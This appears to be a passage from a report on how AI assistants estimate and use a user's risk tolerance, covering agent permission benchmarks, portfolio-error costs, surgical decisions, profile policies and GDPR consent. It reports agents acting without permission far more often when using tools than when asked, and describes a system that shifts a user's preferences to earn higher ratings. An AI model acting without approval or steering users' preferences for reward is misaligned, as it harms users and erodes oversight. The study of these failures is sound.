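A user's risk tolerance can help an agent choose how to do a task she has given it. Suppose she asks it to book a flight, and it finds a non-refundable ticket for £180 and a fully refundable one for £240. The non-refundable ticket is cheaper on average if the chance that she cancels is below 25%. A cautious user might prefer the refundable ticket even if the chance is slightly lower. With so little money at stake, though, the agent would learn more by asking how firm her plans are than by estimating her risk tolerance.

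An agent can't infer from a user's risk tolerance whether it has permission to buy a ticket at all. Someone who would happily gamble £180 may still be furious if an agent spends it without asking.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models would act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, including 48 pairs designed to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in her downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves an image to the trash or deletes it permanently. The table shows how each kind of change affected how often the models chose to act.

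| Change in the scenario | Effect on how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user didn't ask for this action | −78 to −100 |
| The action can't be undone | −17 to −63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65 |
| Other people will see the result | −17 to +2 |

Whether the user had asked for the action made by far the biggest difference. The figures for reversibility and cost are less certain, because 13 of the 24 pairs for those features also changed something else.

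Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios. Depending on the model, the agent acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students thought it shouldn't. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so their labels are a rough standard. Agreement with them can also be misleading. A simple keyword rule matched their labels more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

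Every model also asked for permission less often when carrying out a task with simulated tools than when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a company that checks its agent's caution by asking what it would do may overestimate how careful the agent is in practice.

Clear rules worked much better. When a written policy specified when to ask, the three models Pochampally tested were at least 97% accurate. This is a reason to give an agent an instruction such as "ask before spending more than £100" rather than a profile that describes the user as bold and leaves the agent to work out what she would allow. DelegationBench didn't vary the user's risk tolerance, so it can't show whether such a profile would make models ask less often.

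### Which actions people want to approve

How much control people want to keep depends heavily on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. For each of nine tasks from different areas of life, respondents rated how much an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.07 for personal finance, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health.

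Responses also varied widely within each area. For personal finance, 17.0% wanted the AI to do the entire task and 18.7% wanted it to do none of it, though this was partly because respondents saw different financial tasks. People who trusted the AI more with a task wanted it to do more of it. Their general attitude to AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors.

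Some respondents wanted the AI to do most of the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted it to find appointment times and ask for approval before confirming any. Only 8.8% of the written descriptions explicitly mentioned this kind of control, but the survey had asked how the AI should do the task and hadn't asked whether it should seek approval.

Wheeler and colleagues didn't test whether reversibility matters, but a smaller study suggests that it might. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send emails. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

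The average rating was 4.65 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The lowest rating was for finding the final version of an assignment to submit. The researchers considered this the highest-stakes task, but the agent only identified the file, so students could check it before submitting. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought a person should have reviewed it first.

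The email couldn't be unsent, and another person would read it. The study can't show which of these mattered more to the students. If having another reader mattered more, current models may be missing something important, because visibility to other people had almost no effect on the models in DelegationBench. The students also rated the email as the agent's least successful work, which may have made them more eager to check it.

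A single risk score would have worked badly for these students. They were fairly relaxed about the agent searching their files, but they wanted it to stop before sending an email. An agent relying on one score could have sent the email without asking if the score was high, or asked permission for every search if it was low.

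## What should an assistant do with an uncertain estimate?

An estimate of a user's risk tolerance only has to be accurate enough for the decision that depends on it. A moderate error does little harm when she is deciding how much of her savings to hold in stocks, but a much smaller one can matter a great deal when she is deciding whether to have an operation.

### What a wrong stock share costs

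Merton's rule balances the reward from stocks against their risk. If a user holds a share w of her wealth in stocks, she values the portfolio about as much as a safe investment that beats the normal safe rate by this much each year:

value = w × expected excess return − ½ × γ × variance × w²

The reward rises in proportion to w, but the cost of the risk rises with its square. The value peaks at the share that Merton's rule recommends. If she holds e more or less than that, she loses:

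yearly cost = ½ × γ × variance × e²

Suppose a user's risk-aversion coefficient (γ) is 3, stock volatility is 18% and the expected excess return is 5%, which makes her best share in stocks about 51%. Moving to 61% adds 0.5 percentage points to her expected annual return, but also adds risk that she would give up 0.55 points of return to avoid. She loses the difference, about 0.05% of her wealth a year. Moving from 61% to 71% adds the same return, but she would give up 0.65 points to avoid the added risk, so she loses about 0.15%, three times as much as in the first step.

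| Error in the stock share | Yearly cost | On £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.01% | £6 |
| 10 points | 0.05% | £24 |
| 20 points | 0.19% | £97 |
| 30 points | 0.44% | £219 |
| 50 points | 1.2% | £608 |

*A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner, 2016) derives the same squared relationship for investors whose portfolios drift from the best mix because trading is expensive. The loss from that gap depends on its size, not its cause, so the formula also applies when an assistant misjudges the user's risk tolerance.

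A single 0–10 rating of risk tolerance is typically off by about 1.5 points. Current models change the stock share they recommend by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points for each point of the rating, so their recommendation would typically be off by 8 to 12 percentage points, at a cost of 0.03% to 0.07% a year. But about one user in twenty gives a rating that differs from her true tolerance by at least twice the typical error, which costs her at least four times as much.

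Underestimating γ costs the user more than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose her γ is 3. If the assistant estimates it as 2, it recommends 77% in stocks, which costs her 0.32% a year. If it estimates 4, it recommends 39%, which costs her 0.08% a year.

These figures may be too low if a wrong portfolio also leads people to save the wrong amount. *Does Household Finance Matter?* (Bhamra and Uppal, 2018) models households that put too much money into a few familiar assets. The direct loss is about 1% a year, but including the effects on saving and on the split between safe and risky assets makes the total four times as large. Misjudging risk tolerance is a different mistake, so the same multiple may not apply.

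### Why an operation is different

A user can hold any share of her savings in stocks and change it next year, but a back operation is all or nothing and can't be undone.

In a yes-or-no decision, an error in an estimate does no harm unless it changes the answer, in which case the user loses the whole difference in value between the two options. The operation in the earlier example, with its 60% chance of a cure, is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.94, to the user on the standard gamble's scale. If her present life with back pain is worth 0.92 to her, she should have the operation. An assistant that overestimates the value of her present life by 0.01 will still recommend it. If the assistant overestimates by 0.03, it will advise against the operation and she will lose 0.02, which is as bad as a needless 2% chance of immediate death.

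Reducing the assistant's error from 0.03 to 0.025 would not help her, while reducing it to 0.015 would remove the loss. The assistant should therefore check whether the plausible values of her present state lead to different recommendations. If the operation had a 95% chance of success, it would be the better choice whether she valued her present state at 0.92 or 0.95, so the assistant could stop measuring. If the chance were 60%, the assistant should tell her that the decision depends on how bad she finds her pain.

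Errors about stocks also partly cancel out over the years, because she can revise the decision many times. She may decide about her back only once, and nothing can make up for a fatal fall from the ridge.

### Comparing the policies

An assistant could ignore risk tolerance and give everyone standard advice. It could follow the user's latest answer, or shrink that answer towards the average with Kelley's formula. It could also ask again when answers conflict, show the user several options with their consequences, or keep a profile that the user can see and edit.

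The table uses the cost formula to give rough estimates of the average yearly cost of errors under some of these policies, for users with £50,000. The estimates assume that users rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, that their answers vary as much as those in the German panel, and that the ratings have a reliability of 0.57. They also assume that the best stock share rises by 6.5 percentage points with each point of true tolerance, roughly as in current models. γ is set to 3 in the formula for everyone.

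| Policy | User with average tolerance | Average over all users | User with unusual tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice for everyone | £0 | £34 | £135 |
| Latest answer, taken literally | £25 | £25 | £25 |
| Latest answer, shrunk towards the average | £8 | £14 | £33 |
| Average of three answers | £8 | £8 | £8 |

The unusual user is two standard deviations from the average, or about 3.6 points on the scale. The three answers need independent errors.

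Taking a user's answer at face value is better than ignoring it only if the answer's reliability is above 0.5. Below that, error accounts for more than half of the variation in answers. The four-statement question in the Survey of Consumer Finances is borderline, with a two-year retest correlation of 0.47, and a typical lottery task is far lower, at 0.25. Shrinking the answer toward the population average does at least as well on average as either policy, whatever the reliability.

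**Standard advice** works when the right answer hardly depends on risk tolerance, as with an emergency fund or proper walking boots. It fails people who are unusual or in unusual circumstances. In *Practical Finance*, Choi, Liu and Liu (2025) calculated the best stock share over a lifetime for 5,103 combinations of risk aversion, income and market conditions. Compared with that share, holding 60% in stocks throughout was equivalent to losing 3.75% of lifetime consumption on average. The loss was 2% for holding "100 minus your age" and 11.85% for holding only stocks, the latter mainly because of enormous losses for the most risk-averse. These averages weight every combination equally, however rare, and cover risk aversion (γ) from 4 to 10, so they don't measure the population's losses from these rules.

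Much of what standard advice misses has nothing to do with tolerance. Choi and his co-authors treat future income as something like a safe bond that the user already owns:

stock share = Merton's share × (1 + value of future income / savings)

In their example, a 55-year-old with a γ of 7 has $1 million in savings and future income worth about $925,000. Merton's rule alone would put 15.5% of her savings in stocks, and counting her future income raises this to about 30%. An assistant that had her exact γ but left out her salary and pension would therefore set her stock share about 15 percentage points too low.

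The security of that income matters too. *Life-Cycle Welfare Losses from Rules-of-Thumb Asset Allocation* (Bagliano, Fugazza and Nicodano, 2020) found that common age-based rules cost workers almost nothing if they face no risk of long-term unemployment, but 3% to 9% of annual consumption if they do. *Simple Allocation Rules and Optimal Portfolio Choice Over the Lifecycle*, by Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, found that the best portfolio varies particularly with wealth and the expected return on stocks. An assistant should therefore ask about the user's job and savings before it tries to refine a risk tolerance rating from 6 to 6.4.

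A couple with joint savings may find that no single portfolio suits them both. *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules?* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2016) shows that two investors who must share a portfolio can lose significantly if their attitudes to risk differ widely.

**Following the latest answer** is best for a user who has changed her mind after careful thought. It also serves people with unusual attitudes to risk as well as it serves everyone else. It fails the user who answers in a panic after a market crash.

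Shrinking a user's answer towards the middle is useful when the assistant can get only one answer. But it misrepresents people whose attitudes really are extreme, and they have no way of knowing that the assistant has adjusted their answer.

**Asking again when answers conflict** works best when the user can say which answer she meant, as in Bakshi and colleagues' scripted test. It doesn't catch a mistake she makes twice. It also tries her patience, so an assistant should do it only for decisions where the two answers would lead to noticeably different advice.

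**Showing several options** avoids a problem with every policy based on ratings. Kimball (2020), in *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, points out that advisers usually measure how a client's risk aversion ranks in the population, while economic theory needs its actual value. A rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't determine how much a client should hold in stocks, so the assistant has to invent a conversion. If it shows her the portfolios instead, she can choose between them without that conversion.

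For example, assume that a safe account pays 3%, stocks are expected to return 8%, and returns follow a bell curve. The assistant could then offer the user these choices for her £50,000:

| Share in stocks | Average gain in a year | One year in 20, she loses more than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | £2,250 | £2,200 |
| 60% | £3,000 | £5,900 |
| 90% | £3,750 | £9,600 |

In *Risk Information and Retirement Investment Choices Under Prospect Theory*, Bateman, Lai and Stevens asked people to rank three retirement portfolios under nine ways of presenting the risk. Their results support describing the chance of extreme outcomes, as the last column of the table does. People's tendency to make errors varied with their financial literacy, so the same table will help some users more than others.

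The options an assistant offers can also steer the user. *Retirement Savings Portfolio Management* (2006) simulated savers who use simple rules of thumb and found that their welfare depends heavily on the options they get. A user who always picks the middle option would hold 60% in stocks if the assistant offered 30%, 60% and 90%, but 30% if it offered 10%, 30% and 50%.

**A visible, dated profile** is most useful to someone who uses the assistant for years. It should have a separate entry for each area of life and keep the user's own words, as in this invented example:

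| Area | Evidence | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | "7 out of 10", then "5 out of 10" | January and July 2026 | Stated, conflict not yet discussed |
| Back operation | "I'd rather live with this than risk it getting worse" | March 2026 | Stated |
| Mountain walks | Chose exposed routes twice | August 2026 | Inferred, not confirmed |

The dates help because models tend to rely on outdated preferences, as Li and colleagues found. The status column lets the user reject a guess before it affects any advice. But a profile doesn't help users who never open it. A user may also edit the profile on the worst day of a market crash, so the assistant should keep the earlier entries instead of overwriting them.

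The assistant can combine these policies. For her savings, it could use a shrunken estimate to choose which portfolios to show first. For the back operation, it should describe the outcomes and ask what she prefers, because relying on an average of other patients' attitudes could lead to an irreversible choice.

### Is it ever right to override the user?

Suppose a user says she is unwilling to take any risk with her savings. Statistically, her true tolerance is probably a little higher. The assistant could act on the statistics and recommend some stocks, or take her at her word.

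The case for correcting her answer is that she presumably wants advice that fits her real attitude. If she ticked the wrong box, following her answer doesn't respect her wishes. Excessive caution can also be costly. In the lifetime model by Choi, Liu and Liu, never holding stocks cost the equivalent of 7.86% of consumption on average, more than following either of the two common rules of thumb.

Bakshi and colleagues argue that the client should state her own willingness to take risks, while her age, income and wealth bear on her capacity to take them. Using those facts to adjust her stated willingness assumes that the assistant can judge her attitude better than she can. If she gives a cautious answer, adjusting it could correct a mistake or override her real preference, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which.

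Capponi and colleagues give a different reason to go against a client's wishes. In their model, stocks offer more return for each unit of risk during recessions, which is when clients typically want to hold less. Cutting the stock share then worsens the ratio of return to risk by more than raising it by the same amount would improve it. As a middle course, they suggest keeping the share fixed through good times and bad. But clients have other interests besides this ratio. A client who can't sleep during a recession may reasonably accept a worse ratio for a calmer year, and one who already distrusts algorithms is unlikely to forgive an assistant that ignored her and then lost money.

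Asking the user to reconsider her choices seems like an obvious way to resolve an uncertain estimate. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a method in which people make hypothetical choices about retirement investments, some of which present the same decision in different ways. The researchers then show them where their choices conflict and let them change their answers. A later version (Benjamin, 2022) reports a demonstration with 601 Cornell University students. The method assumes that the choices people make after reconsidering are a better guide to their preferences than their first ones.

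Some evidence suggests that people welcome the chance to reconsider inconsistent choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which principles of consistent choice they wanted to follow. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. When participants' lottery choices broke a principle they had endorsed, they could revise their choices or their endorsement of the principle. Many wanted to follow the principles and changed their choices to fit.

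But a user's revised choice may not reflect her preferences any better than her first one. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) suggests that some people may break these principles on purpose and think they are right to. It also says the existing tests involve some "education" or "preaching". A user may change her answer because she sees her mistake, or because the assistant has made clear which answer it considers rational.

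Asking the user about two conflicting answers resolves the conflict if she recognises one as a slip, but leaves other cases open. It works best if the assistant makes clear that she can keep both answers. If she can explain the difference, for example by saying that one pot of money is for her daughter, the assistant should record the reason and stop treating the answers as a conflict.

When the assistant can't ask, it should at least tell the user about any adjustment it makes. If she answers 8, it could explain that it has started from 7 because people who give this answer tend to score somewhat lower the next time, and that she can change it back. Bakshi and colleagues recommend making such adjustments in a separate calculation that a company can check and explain, rather than through an instruction to the model. An assistant should be especially reluctant to recommend more risk than the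 user has said she will accept, because she can easily add stocks later but can't reverse a loss she never agreed to risk.

A user's risk tolerance is separate from their capacity to bear losses. The assistant can accept a risk tolerance rating of 9 out of 10 and still advise against shares if the user can't afford a loss.

### When the assistant changes what it measures

The assistant can change the user's risk tolerance through its advice or through how it asks about risk, and none of these policies accounts for that.

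*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an AI system should aim for when its actions can change what a person wants. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he didn't want to see such material beforehand.

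Something similar could happen with risk tolerance, even if no one intended it. Suppose users who own more shares consult the assistant more often and rate it higher. Training the assistant to earn higher ratings would encourage replies that make cautious users bolder. Their later answers would seem to confirm that the bolder advice suited them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

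| Preferences the assistant serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | It can gain by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Any influence counts as good if she approves afterwards |
| Those she had at the start | It may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without it | It can't help her improve on them |
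| All of them, acting only if every version of her would be at least as well off as without it | It may never be able to act |

Making a system plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead may still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that these failures are possible, but not that they are common. Some influence is welcome. A user who learns how a diversified fund works may become more willing to own one, and would probably be grateful to the assistant. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example can make the same influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics, so someone still has to judge which influence is legitimate.

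A company can at least test whether its assistant changes people's risk tolerance. Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence as the difference between a person's preferences and what they would have become if the system had done nothing. To estimate that difference, a company could ask volunteers about their risk tolerance, delay investment advice for a random half of them, and ask everyone again six months later. If the advised group had become more tolerant of risk than the other group, the advice would be the likely cause.

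Market returns can also create a feedback loop. An assistant recommends more shares, the market rises, the user feels bolder and says so, and the assistant recommends still more. By the time the market falls, she may hold far more than she wanted at the start. Asking about her risk tolerance at fixed intervals and recording recent returns next to each answer would both help.

The assistant should ask about risk before it recommends anything, to limit its own influence on the answer. It should keep the wording the same to compare answers over time, and vary the wording to test whether an answer depends on how the question was asked. "One year in 20, you lose more than £5,900" and "19 years in 20, you lose less than £5,900 or make a gain" describe the same portfolio. If the user accepts it in one version and rejects it in the other, the assistant shouldn't record either answer as settled.

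### Consent and control over the profile

Users often don't know that an assistant has estimated their risk tolerance. Someone who connects her bank account to get help with a budget hasn't obviously agreed to let the assistant estimate how much risk she is willing to take, much less to let its owner use that estimate to sell investments to her.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such estimates. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as her economic situation, health, personal preferences or behaviour. A company needs a legal basis to profile her, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that her rights don't outweigh. It must collect data for specific purposes and can't freely reuse the data for incompatible purposes. If it relies on consent, she must be able to withdraw it as easily as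 she gave it.

Health data have stricter protection than other personal data, and companies often need explicit consent to use them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers information that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. A profile entry about a user's back operation clearly reveals something about her health, but a general rating of her risk tolerance probably doesn't, unless the assistant inferred it from her medical decisions.

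The regulation gives her the right to see her data, to correct inaccurate data, and in some circumstances to have them erased. Correcting an estimate is awkward because if the assistant has inferred a 7 and she says she is a 4, neither number is easy to prove. She can ask to add a statement to incomplete data, and an editable profile would make this simpler. Her right to take data to another service is narrower, because it covers data she provided, which European regulators have interpreted to exclude a company's inferences.

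Further limits apply to a company's fully automated decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score that largely determines whether someone can get insurance. It is more likely to apply to an agent that trades a user's pension based on the score than to a suggestion the user is free to ignore.

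California's privacy law also counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. Consumers can generally ask to see these inferences, although the law exempts some data that federal financial privacy rules cover.

Legal consent doesn't guarantee that a user understands what she has agreed to. An assistant could make consent more meaningful by showing her its first estimate before using it, explaining where the estimate came from and which advice it would change, and asking whether to keep it. If she declines, the assistant can still ask about risk when a decision requires it and discard the answer afterwards. She would have to repeat herself, but a fresh answer is about as reliable as a stored one, so the advice she gets needn't be much worse.
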